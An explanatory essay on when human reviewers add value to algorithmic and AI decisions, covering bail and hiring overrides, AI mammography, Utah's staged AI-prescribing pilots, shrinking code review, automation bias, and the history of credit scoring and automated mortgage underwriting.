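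Suppose the invented lender's software approves 7,000 of the 10,000 applicants and 350 of them default. Those 350 approvals were mistakes, but nobody knows how many of the 3,000 refusals were also mistakes. If every refused applicant would have defaulted, the software's error rate is 3.5 percent. If every one would have repaid, it is 33.5 percent. The lender's choice about its officers depended on whether the rate was 2 percent or 5 percent, so it can't use its loan records to decide.

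The evidence from overrides is equally one-sided. The lender learns whether a loan officer was right only when he lends to someone the software would have refused. An officer who overrides the software only to refuse applicants it would have approved can therefore go a whole career without a visible mistake. New software trained on the lender's repayment records also learns only from people who received loans.

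A lender could find out whether the applicants it normally refuses would repay by approving a small random sample of them and accepting the losses. A court can hardly release people at random to measure outcomes. Radiology has a milder form of the same problem, because doctors order follow-up tests mainly when an X-ray looks suspicious. Agarwal and colleagues therefore judged every answer against the average opinion of five chest specialists. This gave them a standard for every patient, but it measures agreement with good doctors, not whether the patient has the disease.

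### Judges and managers who overrule the machine

The most careful attempt to get around selective labels is a study of bail decisions, *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023). It covers 62 judges who handled 37,855 cases in a large mid-Atlantic US city between 2016 and 2020. An algorithm scored each defendant's risk of missing court or being rearrested before trial, and recommended release or detention. The judges could overrule it for any reason. They detained 12 percent of the defendants it recommended releasing and released 54 percent of those it recommended detaining.

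A judge who releases more people will usually see more of them rearrested, even if she predicts risk perfectly. Angelova and colleagues therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. For a judge who released 80 percent of defendants, they asked how many would have missed court or been rearrested if the 80 percent with the lowest risk scores had been released instead. Some of those defendants had been in jail, so their outcomes were missing.

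Angelova and colleagues estimated the algorithm's results by comparing judges. The court's rota assigned judges to cases almost at random, so every judge saw a similar mix of defendants, but some released far more of them than others. If a judge had released everyone, her misconduct rate would have been the rate for the whole group. No judge did, but some came close, so the researchers plotted each judge's misconduct rate against her release rate and extended the line to 100 percent. They estimated that the misconduct rate would be 14.7 percent if the court released everyone. They then repeated the calculation for defendants below each cut-off on the risk score to get the algorithm's results at every release rate they needed.

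About 90 percent of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overruled it, and nearly 70 percent did no better than if they had chosen their overrides at random. On average, misconduct among released defendants was 2.4 percentage points (15 percent) higher than it would have been under the algorithm at the same release rate. These results depend on extrapolating how detained defendants would have behaved if released. When Angelova and colleagues instead assumed only the best and worst possible outcomes for those defendants, the share of judges who did worse than the algorithm could have been anything from 0 to 98 percent. The main findings held when they extrapolated in other ways and when they counted only missed court dates or only new arrests.

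The other 10 percent of judges, about six people, did better than the algorithm. They had about as much experience as their colleagues and overruled the algorithm about as often, for defendants who looked similar on paper. They differed in how they used facts that the algorithm left out. In a survey, they put more weight on mental health, drug use and whether a defendant could afford bail, while the less accurate judges put more weight on demographic facts such as race. The better judges were also much less likely to have worked in law enforcement.

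Less accurate judges reacted to unrelated cases. After hearing the case of someone arrested for a serious violent crime while on pretrial release, they released fewer of the other defendants. A graph in *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* (2024), a summary by NBER, the US research organisation that issued the study, shows their release rate falling by about 12 percentage points within two work periods. The more accurate judges showed no such drop.

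Angelova and colleagues could estimate the share of good judges much more reliably than they could identify them, because the figures for individual judges were too imprecise. A court that might want to let only the better judges overrule the algorithm would therefore have to choose between limiting everyone's overrides, including the good ones, and teaching all the judges to look at the facts that the best ones use. Bail also suits the comparison between judges and the algorithm unusually well, because the law there lets judges consider only the risk of misconduct. A sentencing judge has several aims, and a prediction of rearrest covers only part of them.

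In hiring, managers who overrule a test also tend to get worse results. Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2015), in *Discretion in Hiring*, examined 15 firms that hired for simple service jobs similar to call centre work. The firms introduced an online test that rated applicants green, yellow or red, and encouraged managers to consider the rating but did not require them to follow it. The median worker left after 99 days, so retention mattered a great deal to the firms. Workers hired after the firms introduced the test stayed about 25 percent longer.

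Managers differed in how often they made exceptions, such as hiring an applicant rated yellow while one rated green went without a job. Among 445 managers, those whose exception rate was one standard deviation higher hired people who stayed 6 to 7 percent less time. Where the firms recorded output per hour, Hoffman and colleagues found no sign that these workers were more productive, which could have justified their shorter stays.

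The selective labels problem arises here too, because an applicant who is never hired has no length of service to measure. Hoffman and colleagues partly got around this by looking at applicants whom managers passed over at first and hired in a later month. Those with green ratings stayed about 14 percent longer than the red applicants hired ahead of them. They stayed only 4 percent longer than the yellow applicants hired ahead of them, and that difference could have been chance.

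This evidence is weaker than the bail study's because nobody assigned applicants to managers at random. The researchers also couldn't see job offers, so some "exceptions" may have been second choices after a green applicant declined. The pattern held when they looked only at cases with at least as many green applicants as jobs, which makes that explanation less likely. Even so, the result doesn't show that managers should never make exceptions. These managers rarely supervised the people they hired, so they had little chance to learn from their mistakes, and a manager choosing a colleague for skilled work may know much more that a test doesn't measure.

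### Where people and AI did better together

The strongest evidence for combining people with AI comes from breast cancer screening in Sweden, where two radiologists read every mammogram in the standard procedure. A trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women either to that procedure or to one with AI (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026, *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*). The AI determined whether one or two radiologists would read each mammogram and helped them detect suspicious areas. Radiologists using AI detected 80.5 percent of the cancers, compared with 73.8 percent for two radiologists without it. In both groups, radiologists correctly cleared 98.5 percent of the healthy women, and those using AI had less reading to do.

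Screening misses become visible when a woman is diagnosed with cancer between screening rounds or within two years. These "interval cancers" occurred at a rate of 1.55 per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the other. Given the group sizes in The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*, that is about 82 cancers against 93, a difference that could be due to chance. The detection rates imply that screening found about 338 cancers with AI and 262 without, so most of the improvement in the detection rate came from finding more cancers at screening, and only a little from fewer appearing later. Some of the extra cancers would probably have surfaced after the two years ended, and others might never have caused harm. A cancer that the radiologists didn't find and that wasn't diagnosed in the following two years doesn't count as a miss, so selective labels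 affect even a large randomised trial.

The trial shows that adding AI improved on two radiologists working without it. The trial had no group in which the AI worked alone, so it can't show whether the radiologists improved on the AI. In the terms of the meta-analysis, Gommers and colleagues measured the gain over people alone, which was usually positive in the earlier experiments too. Their result weakens one pessimistic reading of the radiology experiment, that experts can't benefit from a machine's help. In Sweden the AI not only put a number on the screen but also determined where the radiologists' time went, much as exception handling does.

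Pooling separate opinions is another way to combine people and machines. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes research on more than 40,000 diagnoses of over 2,100 realistic written cases. Groups that mixed medical professionals with AI models were more accurate than groups of only professionals or only models. Adding one AI model to a group of people improved the diagnoses, and so did adding people to a group of models, because the two made different errors that partly cancelled out.

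This changes what the older results seem to imply about people whom a machine outperforms, since they can still add something if their answer counts as a separate vote. The radiology experiment supports this. On a standard measure of accuracy that runs from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for perfection, the AI scored 0.85, and a statistical formula that combined its estimates with the radiologists' own scored 0.88. So the radiologists had useful information, but lost the benefit when they combined the estimates themselves. An institution that wanted the most accurate answer might therefore ask its staff for an opinion before they see the machine's, and let a formula make the final judgment. But that takes at least as much staff time as ordinary review. It may also fail in the way Athey and colleagues describe, if people put less effort into their opinions when they no longer make the final decision.

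The AI in most of these studies is old by late-2026 standards. The experiments in the meta-analysis ended in mid-2023, the X-ray software dates from 2019, and the Swedish women attended screening in 2021 and 2022. Better models will outperform people on more tasks, and Vaccaro and colleagues found that adding people did harm on tasks where the AI outperformed them. Newer models may also reduce the reviewer's information advantage. The X-ray software used only the image, but a model that can read text could also use the clinical history. Reviewers would then have an advantage only in facts that nobody has written down, such as a leg that broke this morning.

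## How does a recommendation turn into the decision?

Some institutions hand the final judgment to the machine on purpose. They begin by having a person approve every answer it gives, then withdraw that person in stages if the results are good. In others, the machine gains real authority without anyone deciding that it should, because the reviewers keep their formal authority but check less of what they sign.

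### A planned handover in Utah

In October 2026, Nolla Health began a one-year pilot in Utah in which an AI prescribes acne treatment. Patients pay from $4.99 a month (Bruce, 2026, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*). They answer questions about their health and photograph their faces, and the AI chooses a treatment. According to KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*, the AI prescribes only medicines applied to the skin and passes other cases to the company's clinicians. Practising medicine normally requires a state licence, but Utah's Office of AI Policy can temporarily relax such rules so that a company can test a product.

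The pilot has three stages, which the company described in a post quoted in ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026):

1. For the first 100 patients, two physicians independently review and approve every prescription before the patient gets it.
2. For up to 500 patients, the AI issues prescriptions directly, and a physician reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly.
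3. After that, a physician reviews a 10 percent sample each month, plus every case with a side effect or an escalation.

The AI can move to the next stage only if it has agreed with physicians in 95 percent of cases, no patient has had a serious adverse event, and the state has approved in writing. From the start of the second stage, the AI makes the final judgment. A physician still reviews every case, which can make the change seem small, but a patient given the wrong cream may have used it for a week before the review.

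Another company, Doctronic, has run a similar pilot since January 2026, in which an AI renews existing prescriptions for about 190 medicines. For each group of medicines, Doctronic's physicians check the first 250 requests before anything goes to a pharmacy and the next 1,000 afterwards, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026). After that, they check a random sample of about 10 percent, according to *The Chatbot Will See You Now* by the law firm Dinsmore.

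Progress has been slow. About three months in, a clinician still had to authorise every request, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Nonalgorithmic cites state data showing that patients made 2,317 requests between January and September, and that the AI completed fewer than 600 of them. Eleven of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board signed a letter of concern about the plan, and the Utah Department of Commerce replied in its *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026). The consumer group Public Citizen, in its *Letter to Utah Office of AI Policy* (2026), cites medical scholars' warning that such designs make human review "episodic rather than continuous".

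A staged handover makes someone take responsibility for each step and gives the state a chance to refuse. But it covers only one product at a time. Michelle Mello of Stanford, quoted in Stanford Law School's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI*, warns that a first approval can quickly lead to much wider use than anyone intended. Utah has since allowed a third company, Legion Health, to renew some psychiatric medicines. Nolla's chief medical adviser told KSL that he hopes to extend the acne service to 13-year-olds and sees promise in treating urinary infections and influenza.

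### What error rate could these checks detect?

If each of Nolla's first 100 patients gets one prescription, the AI passes as long as physicians disagree with it no more than five times. An AI with a true disagreement rate of 10 percent would pass about 6 percent of the time, and one with a rate of 8 percent would pass about 18 percent of the time. The first stage would therefore stop most systems that are much worse than the target, but it would let through nearly one in five that are moderately worse.

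It is a much weaker test for rare, serious harm. If none of 100 patients has a serious adverse event, the true rate could still be as high as 3 percent, at the usual 95 percent confidence level. After 500 patients without one, it could still be as high as 0.6 percent. Nolla's adviser points out that the company also tested more than 10,000 cases beforehand, which is more useful for finding common mistakes than for predicting how real patients will react.

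In the third stage, what physicians can detect depends on how many people use the service. The volumes below are invented.

| Prescriptions a month | Cases reviewed | Highest error rate consistent with a month of no errors found |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 20 | 14% |
| 1,000 | 100 | 3% |
| 5,000 | 500 | 0.6% |

Reviewing one case in ten also means that the AI makes an average of ten errors for every one a physician sees. It has to make 29 errors for there to be a 95 percent chance that physicians have seen at least one. A higher volume of cases makes those 29 errors happen sooner but doesn't reduce their number. Physicians then have to recognise the errors they see. If they caught only 40 percent of them, like the invented lender's officers, the AI would make an average of 25 errors for each one caught.

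Gradual deterioration is even harder to see. If an AI's error rate doubles from 2 to 4 percent, the next monthly sample of 100 reviews still has a 23 percent chance of showing two errors or fewer, which is no more than physicians would have expected before the change.

Errors are easier to catch with acne because patients notice many of them themselves. They check in weekly, and those who don't improve go to a clinician. When software wrongly refuses someone a loan or a benefit, there is no such signal, so a sample of the same size would be the only way to find the errors.

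The 95 percent target has a different weakness. The two physicians work independently of each other, but both review a prescription the AI has already written, so their agreement may partly reflect a tendency to go along with it. The company could remove that influence by having one of them prescribe without seeing the AI's choice.

An overall agreement rate can also hide frequent disagreement over refusals. Doctronic reports 97 percent agreement with doctors. In a hypothetical batch of 1,000 requests, doctors might agree with 940 of the AI's 950 approvals but only 30 of its 50 refusals, which is 97 percent agreement overall but 60 percent on refusals. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic Final Agreement* (2026) addresses this by requiring separate monthly agreement rates for approvals and refusals.

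### When output grows faster than review

The most common way to lose control of decisions unintentionally is to have too many of them. The best current measurements come from software development, where a machine produces a code change and a person is supposed to check it before it takes effect. This arrangement is familiar, although a code change is not a decision about a person.

In June 2025 a mid-sized software company told its engineers to double their output with AI within a year. It measured output in pull requests, which are proposed code changes that a colleague normally reviews. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. By the end, AI had written about 90 percent of the changes, and output per developer had roughly doubled. The number of developers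 also grew, so the total number of changes rose to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, while the number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times.

| Share of code changes with | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| Human approval without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| An automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

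People were doing more review in absolute terms, even though their share of it fell. Multiplying each share by the growth in volume shows that they commented on about 1.7 times as many changes as before, roughly matching the growth in the number of reviewers. The typical reviewer still commented on about three changes a month, and handled the extra load by approving about twice as many changes without comment as before. The number of changes that no person reviewed grew about ninefold.

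Reviewers don't seem to have been especially lenient with AI-written changes. He and colleagues compared changes of similar size by the same author in the same month, and found that AI-written ones were just as likely to get a human review and received about 9 percent more comments. The volume of changes reduced the attention given to all of them. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found a similar pattern across 224 organisations that develop AI or run notable AI projects. By June 2026, human comments per thousand lines had fallen to 36 percent of their early-2024 level for changes made with AI, and to 46 percent for the rest. In those organisations, though, people did review AI-assisted changes less often than others, typically by about 8 percentage points.

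The software company saw no sudden fall in quality, and the share of changes that reversed an earlier one (reverts) declined slightly. One explanation is that the lost reviews had been catching few serious errors, so the company lost little. But developers revert a change only when someone notices a problem, and fewer people were now reading the code. The growing number of changes also dilutes the share. He and colleagues add that reverts miss many defects and are a poor measure of how hard the code will be to maintain. Their data are good evidence that the volume of changes led to less review, but only weak evidence that this was harmless.

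Late in the study, after running short of reviewers, the company revised its rules and began sending some changes through AI review and automatic approval. Developers elsewhere described a similar sequence in interviews for *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026). They suggested that rising volume pushed them to use AI for reviewing, although that study's correlations can't establish the cause. In its survey, 79 percent of respondents used AI to understand a change or guide their review, so a reviewer may read every change and still know only what the AI has reported about it.

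Adding AI reviewers helps less than adding the same number of independent reviewers. *Judgement in the Age of Jev* (Hill, 2026) cites a test in which nine leading language models acting as judges supplied about as much information as two independent votes.

Caseworkers and doctors can face the same pressure when managers give them more files because the software is faster. Critics accuse some US health insurers' doctors of signing off on denials too quickly to have read the files.

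### Defaults, explanations, blame and lost skill

Even reviewers with plenty of time may stop disagreeing with the machine, because of how the institution arranges their work.

The first cause is the default, meaning what happens if the reviewer does nothing. A loan officer who sees "15 percent" on a screen still has to choose, but if the form arrives with "refuse" already filled in, he only has to leave it alone. *Generic Medication Prescription Rates After Health System–Wide Redesign of Default Options Within the Electronic Health Record* (Patel, Day and colleagues, 2016) reports what happened when a US health system made the generic version of a drug the default but let doctors choose the brand by ticking a box. Generic prescribing rose from about 75 percent to 98 percent. Most of those doctors probably had no strong objection to generics, so the effect may be smaller when a reviewer thinks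 the default is wrong. The radiologists in the X-ray experiment had to enter their own estimate, and they moved less than a fifth of the way towards the AI's.

Institutions also tend to ask for reasons only when a reviewer disagrees with the machine. Suppose agreeing takes two minutes and writing up an override takes another ten. An officer could agree with the machine on five other files in those ten minutes, so he will override only the clearest mistakes. The staff of the Polish job centres described earlier faced a similar deterrent. There is a good argument for requiring the extra work, since most of the bail judges and hiring managers in the studies above made things worse when they overrode the machine. An institution that wants careful review as well as fewer bad overrides could also ask for written reasons in a random share of cases where the reviewer agrees.

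Blame works in a similar way but doesn't depend on time. Let p be the reviewer's estimate of the chance that the machine is wrong. If he follows it, he risks blame F with probability p. If he overrides it, he risks blame O with probability 1 − p. To keep his expected blame as low as possible, he should override only when

p > O / (O + F)

If accepting a wrong recommendation and overriding a correct one attract the same blame, a caseworker who wants to minimize blame will override the software whenever he thinks it is more likely wrong than right. If a wrong override attracts four times as much blame, he needs to be 80 percent sure that the software is wrong, so he will still sign if he is only 70 percent sure.

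Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) found some support for unequal blame in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* They asked about 2,000 US adults to judge, as jurors would, a doctor whose treatment had harmed a patient. When the AI had advised standard treatment, participants judged doctors who rejected the advice more harshly than those who accepted it. When the AI had advised an unusual treatment, rejecting it and giving the standard one did not similarly protect doctors from blame. The cases were invented, and a manager may not reason as a juror does. Judges, who don't need a manager to countersign their rulings, override recommendations freely, as the bail judges did.

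The last of these mechanisms removes the ability to disagree. People who rarely do a task unaided become worse at it, and are then less able to step in when the machine fails. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) examined colonoscopies done without AI at four Polish centres, before and after the centres introduced AI to help find growths in the bowel. Doctors found precancerous growths in 28.4 percent of patients before the introduction and 22.4 percent afterwards. Doctors and patients were not assigned at random, so something else that changed at the same time may explain part of the fall. If the effect is real, it weakens any plan that keeps people as a safeguard, because skill declines fastest where the machine does most of the work. Regular practice without the machine would slow the decline, but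 it would use staff time that the machine was meant to save.

### Do people defer to machines or distrust them?

Psychologists have produced strong evidence for both. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno (2026) conclude from decades of such work, in *The social consequences of AI delegation*, that reliance on machines is neither automatic nor uniform, and that researchers should look for the circumstances in which people go from considering a machine's advice to deferring to it.

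*Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) reports the classic automation bias experiment, in which students monitored gauges during a simulated flight. Some had a computer aid that was very reliable but not perfect. When the aid failed to announce an event, the students who had it responded correctly 59 percent of the time, compared with 97 percent for students without an aid. Those with the aid also often followed its wrong instructions, even though accurate gauges in front of them contradicted it.

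Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed this research in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*. They found that the bias affected experts as well as beginners, and that training and instructions did not prevent it. This is a problem for laws that require human oversight and rely on trained reviewers for it. People became complacent mainly when other tasks competed for their attention.

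*Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reports the opposite reaction. In several of its experiments, participants forecast how well business students had done and could stake a bonus on either their own forecasts or a statistical model's. Those who had watched the model make forecasts, and therefore mistakes, were less likely to choose it, even if they had seen it do better than they did. They forgave their own errors more easily than the model's. In later experiments, the same researchers found that people accepted an imperfect model much more readily if they could adjust its forecasts, even slightly. A right to override may therefore make staff more willing to adopt a tool whose answers they will seldom change.

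In *Algorithm Appreciation*, Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) gave people identical advice and told some that it came from an algorithm and others that it came from a person. On tasks such as guessing someone's weight from a photograph, people adjusted their estimates further towards the advice when they thought it came from an algorithm. This preference weakened when they had to choose between the algorithm's estimate and their own. National security professionals, who made forecasts for a living, gave the algorithm's advice less weight than lay people did, and were less accurate as a result.

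Public officials might follow advice selectively, accepting it when it fits what they already believe about a group. *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2023) reports three experiments in the Netherlands that tested this. In one, with 904 citizens, participants were more likely to follow advice that matched ethnic stereotypes, whether it came from an algorithm or a human expert. The third, with 1,345 civil servants, did not find this pattern. It took place soon after a national scandal over discrimination in childcare benefits, which may have made officials more careful. People did not follow an algorithm more than a human expert in any of the three experiments.

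These findings conflict less than you would expect from their names, because the experiments made different comparisons. Skitka and colleagues compared people who had an aid with people who had none. Logg and colleagues, like Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, compared how people responded to advice from a machine and from a person. A caseworker could trust software no more than she trusts a colleague and still fail to check the advice of either.

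Three conditions explain much of the remaining variation in whether people defer to a machine. People turn against a machine when they see it fail. They rely on it more when they are busy with something else. They resist it more when they are experts who have already formed an opinion, as the radiologists had. A loan officer who has a long queue, sees the score before the file, and never learns which refused applicants would have repaid meets all the conditions for deference. That can change abruptly if one of the software's mistakes becomes public, because everyone then sees it at once.

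### Who takes the blame

In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) argues that when an automated system fails, the blame can fall on the nearest human operator, who had little control over what happened. A car's crumple zone protects the people inside, but here the person takes the blame and the technology and its makers avoid much of it. One of Elish's cases is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. The autopilot disconnected after ice blocked the airspeed sensors, and pilots who had little practice flying by hand at that altitude suddenly had to do so. Public accounts focused more on the pilots' mistakes than on the automation that had left them unprepared.

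A reviewer can thus be safer following the machine than overriding it, yet still take the blame when the machine is wrong. His signature shows that a person made the decision, but not how little time he had for the file or that his employer discouraged overrides.

In the later phases of the Doctronic pilot, the AI will decide alone, but the prescription will still name a Doctronic physician as the prescriber (Drug Topics, 2026). That physician is only partly a crumple zone, because the company has accepted that it is liable along with its physicians. The company also says it has malpractice insurance for the AI. A harmed patient can therefore make a claim against the company, but a physician may still have to answer for a prescription that no physician read.

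This gives institutions a reason to keep reviewers who contribute nothing to accuracy. At a 2 percent error rate, the invented lender's officers made decisions slightly worse and cost $18.60 a case, including their time and the delay. If having an officer sign each refusal saved the lender more than that in compensation and bad publicity, it would keep all the officers and let the software make the real decisions.

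## How did credit scores come to decide loans?

American lenders began replacing loan officers' judgment with statistical scores in the late 1950s. They automated small loans first, because an officer's time cost too much compared with the money at stake. Mortgages followed in the 1990s, partly because lenders wanted to be able to sell the loans.

### From department stores to credit bureaus

Before scoring, a loan officer typically checked an application against a series of requirements, such as a maximum ratio of debt payments to income, and might refuse it at the first one it failed. A credit score instead adds up points, so a strength in one area can make up for a weakness in another. To set the points, a statistician finds which facts distinguished past borrowers who repaid from those who defaulted, and gives each fact points. The Federal Reserve Board's *Report to the Congress on Credit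 Scoring* (2007) traces the method to finance companies and the credit departments of large stores. By the end of the 1970s, most of the largest US banks, finance companies and card issuers used it.

A lender's size mattered because a scoring system is expensive to develop but costs little more to apply to a few million cases than to a few hundred. Suppose a model costs $1 million to build and 10 cents per application to run, while an officer costs $20 per application (all invented figures). The model would cost more than $3,300 per application for a lender with 300 applications, but 43 cents for one with 3 million. It would become cheaper than the officer at about 50,000 applications. The statistician also needs enough past defaults to build the model, traditionally at least 1,500. A lender with a 2 percent default rate would need 75,000 past loans to reach that number.

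Credit bureaus, which collect borrowers' records from many lenders, made credit scoring practical for smaller lenders. In the 1960s even the largest bureaus covered only a few cities, but by the late 1980s they held national records. Companies such as Fair Isaac, the maker of the FICO score, used these records to build general-purpose scores, so a small bank could buy a score for each applicant without building its own model. One company therefore calculated the score and another decided how to use it. The EU's highest court has since questioned this division of roles where lenders rely heavily on the score.

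The Federal Reserve Board doubts that lenders could have offered so many small credit card loans at the rates they did without scoring. Each account brings in only a small expected profit, so the loss from one wrong decision is too small to justify the cost of checking it. Banks still used individual judgment for multimillion-dollar business loans, which differ too much from each other for a standard model. Scoring did remove one safeguard from small loans, because an officer who reads an application may notice an error in the credit bureau's record, while a model calculates the score from whatever the record contains.

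### Equal-credit law and the uniform rule

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which Congress passed in 1974 and soon extended, bars lenders from using characteristics such as race, religion, sex or marital status to decide who gets credit. If a bank has 500 loan officers, any of them might break that law, and the bank may have trouble showing why one of them refused a particular applicant. With a scorecard, the bank can show a regulator every fact that counted and how many points each was worth. Regulation B, which puts the act into practice, also allows a scoring system to consider age only if the system is based on data and is statistically sound.

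Mortgage lenders came under similar pressure in the 1990s, after research by the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston drew attention to racial discrimination in their decisions. Gates, Waldron and Zorn (2003), in *Automated Underwriting*, say the resulting calls for more objective decisions helped cause mortgage automation. All three worked for Freddie Mac, which sold the software, but the Federal Reserve Board also concluded that scoring probably makes decisions more consistent and so may leave less room for illegal discrimination.

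The law can't have started the change, because stores were scoring their customers some 15 years before it existed. It more likely encouraged a change that was already saving lenders money. A uniform rule also doesn't guarantee equal results. The Federal Reserve Board found that the facts in its own scoring model did not act as substitutes for race, but that black and Hispanic people had lower average scores than white and Asian people. Applying one rule to everyone helps a lender answer the charge that it treats similar applicants differently, but not the charge that the rule itself puts a group at a disadvantage.

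### Copying the underwriters, then outperforming them

On cost alone, mortgage lenders had good reason to keep their underwriters, the employees who judge whether an application meets the lending rules. A default can cost tens of thousands of dollars, far more than a few hours of an underwriter's time.

In the early 1990s, lenders couldn't find enough underwriters. Interest rates fell in 1992 and 1993, and so many homeowners applied to refinance that approved loans took an average of two months to close, according to Gates and colleagues. Countrywide, a large mortgage lender, had faced a similar shortage during an earlier refinancing boom, and in 1993 it introduced a system called CLUES. Johnson and Tzur-Ilan (2025), in *Credit and Housing Price Effects of Automated Underwriting Adoption*, report that its main purpose was to raise the number of loans per employee, not to change lending standards.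 Its developers observed expert underwriters and turned their decisions into rules. CLUES could approve a loan without further review, but it passed every other application to a person, so it never refused anyone by itself.

Systems that copied expert underwriters also copied their weaknesses. Foote, Loewenstein and Willen explain in *Technological Innovation in Mortgage Underwriting and the Growth in Credit, 1985–2015* that mortgage defaults are too rare for one underwriter to learn much from them. An underwriter may never see enough defaults to know whether a good credit record makes up for a small down payment.

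Congress created two rival companies, Freddie Mac and Fannie Mae, to buy mortgages from lenders, which gives the lenders money for new loans. In the mid-1990s Freddie Mac bought about 1,000 mortgages from an affordable housing programme. Its inspectors then found signs that many did not meet its standards. Staff scored 700 of them in a few hours with a one-page points worksheet, and underwriters then spent six months reviewing all 1,000. Each method approved about half of the loans it covered, but not the same ones.

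Over the next three years, the loans that failed the worksheet went into foreclosure almost three times as often as those that passed. The loans the underwriters had rejected did about as well as the ones they had approved. Foote and colleagues quote an account of the test that describes the six-month review as "not much better (if better) than flipping coins".

The worksheet counted risk points, and a loan with more than 15 failed. Foote and colleagues work through some hypothetical loans, two of which have the same 10 percent down payment:

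- The first borrower has an excellent credit score, which takes off 16 points, but her debt payments would use more than half her income, which adds 30. Her total is 14, so she passes.
- The second borrower's payments would use less than a third of his income, which adds nothing, but his mediocre credit score adds 17 points, so he fails.

Traditional guidelines limited debt payments to about 36 percent of income, so the first borrower would usually have failed and the second would have passed. Freddie Mac's statisticians had found that this ratio predicted default only weakly. People tend to default after a shock such as losing their job, and someone with no income can't afford even a small payment. A large down payment protects the lender better, because a borrower in trouble can usually sell the house for enough to repay the loan.

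Freddie Mac built such formulas into Loan Prospector, software it released in 1995. Its researchers ran the same set of about 1,000 loans through that version and could see how loans turned out when the software and the underwriters disagreed. The figures, from Gates and colleagues, show how often borrowers fell 90 days behind, relative to the average for all the loans, which is set to 1.

| | Underwriters accepted | Underwriters rejected |
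|---|---|---|
| Loan Prospector accepted | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| Loan Prospector did not accept | 1.75 | 1.52 |

The loans that the software accepted performed equally well whether or not the underwriters had approved them. The underwriters had rejected 46 percent of these loans, so giving them a veto would have lost Freddie Mac that good business without making the remaining loans any safer. By 2000 a newer version of the software accepted 87 percent of the whole set, and those loans still performed better than the 52 percent that the underwriters had chosen.

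The test largely avoids the selective labels problem, because Freddie Mac already owned all the loans and could see what happened to the ones it would have rejected. But lenders had already approved all of them, so the comparison left out hopeless applications, which underwriters may be much better at spotting. Freddie Mac was also testing its own product.

### Why "accept" settled the matter

For most ordinary mortgages, Loan Prospector gave one of two answers. "Accept" meant that Freddie Mac would buy the loan without further analysis. "Caution" meant that an underwriter had to review the application by hand, and might still find the loan eligible. The software could therefore approve a loan, but every refusal had to come from a person.

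The lender had the formal authority to refuse a loan that the software had accepted, but little reason to use it. Refusing meant giving up a certain sale to Freddie Mac, which would have borne most of the loss if the borrower defaulted. Freddie Mac and Fannie Mae can make lenders buy back loans that break their guidelines, so the lender's staff still had a reason to check payslips and property values, but not to make their own estimate of the risk.

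Lenders also depended on Freddie Mac's and Fannie Mae's software for the right to sell them some loans. Rival systems could apply the rules the two companies had published for manual use, but some loans qualified only under their unpublished automated rules, and a lender had to use the buyer's own system to sell those. Johnson and Tzur-Ilan add that lenders often ran the software even on loans they meant to keep, because "accept" had become a sign that a loan met the industry's standard.

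Lower cost seems to have been a weak motive at first. In late 1995 an approval from Loan Prospector cost about $400, and lenders also had to pay for equipment and training. One lender said it loved the system but found it "still not cost-effective". In the first half of 1997, lenders put less than a quarter of eligible loans through either company's software. Use jumped in 1998, when lenders would otherwise have had to hire underwriters quickly to handle another refinancing boom. It levelled off at just over 60 percent in 2001. In 2023 lenders used the two companies' systems to underwrite about two thirds of new US mortgages.

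Freddie Mac (2025) announced that lenders who make the most use of its automation spend $1,500 (14 percent) less to produce each loan and finish about five days sooner. These figures come from a press release promoting the software, and lenders who automate heavily may be more efficient for other reasons. Fannie Mae was already claiming savings of up to $1,500 a loan in 2003.

### Faster decisions or different ones?

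Loan Prospector gave lenders quicker answers and new lending rules at the same time. Johnson and Tzur-Ilan separated the two effects by comparing it with Fannie Mae's rival system, Desktop Underwriter. That system came out at about the same time, but its early versions mainly automated Fannie Mae's existing manual guidelines, and it adopted rules like Freddie Mac's only around 1997. Until then, both groups of lenders had automation, but only Loan Prospector's users had the new rules. Lenders apparently chose a system mainly based on which company already bought most of their loans, so the choice was unlikely to reflect the kind of borrower they served.

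Johnson and Tzur-Ilan compared loans the two groups made to people with similar incomes in the same ZIP code and year, from 1992 to 1996. The average share of loans above 2.5 times the borrower's income was 22 percent. After the systems arrived, that share rose by about 2 percentage points more among Loan Prospector's users than in the other group.

House prices also rose. By 1996, prices were about 1.8 percent higher in areas where the early users of Loan Prospector had a market share 4.4 percentage points higher. Prices in those areas had not been growing faster beforehand. Lenders' adoption of Desktop Underwriter had no clear effect on prices, which suggests that the new rules, rather than automation in general, caused the rise.

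Prices in different counties also moved together more closely when lenders there used the same system, though a typical difference in shared use raised the correlation between two counties' price growth by only about 1 percentage point. When the software's rules change, they change at once for every lender that uses it, which is a risk whenever many institutions share one model.

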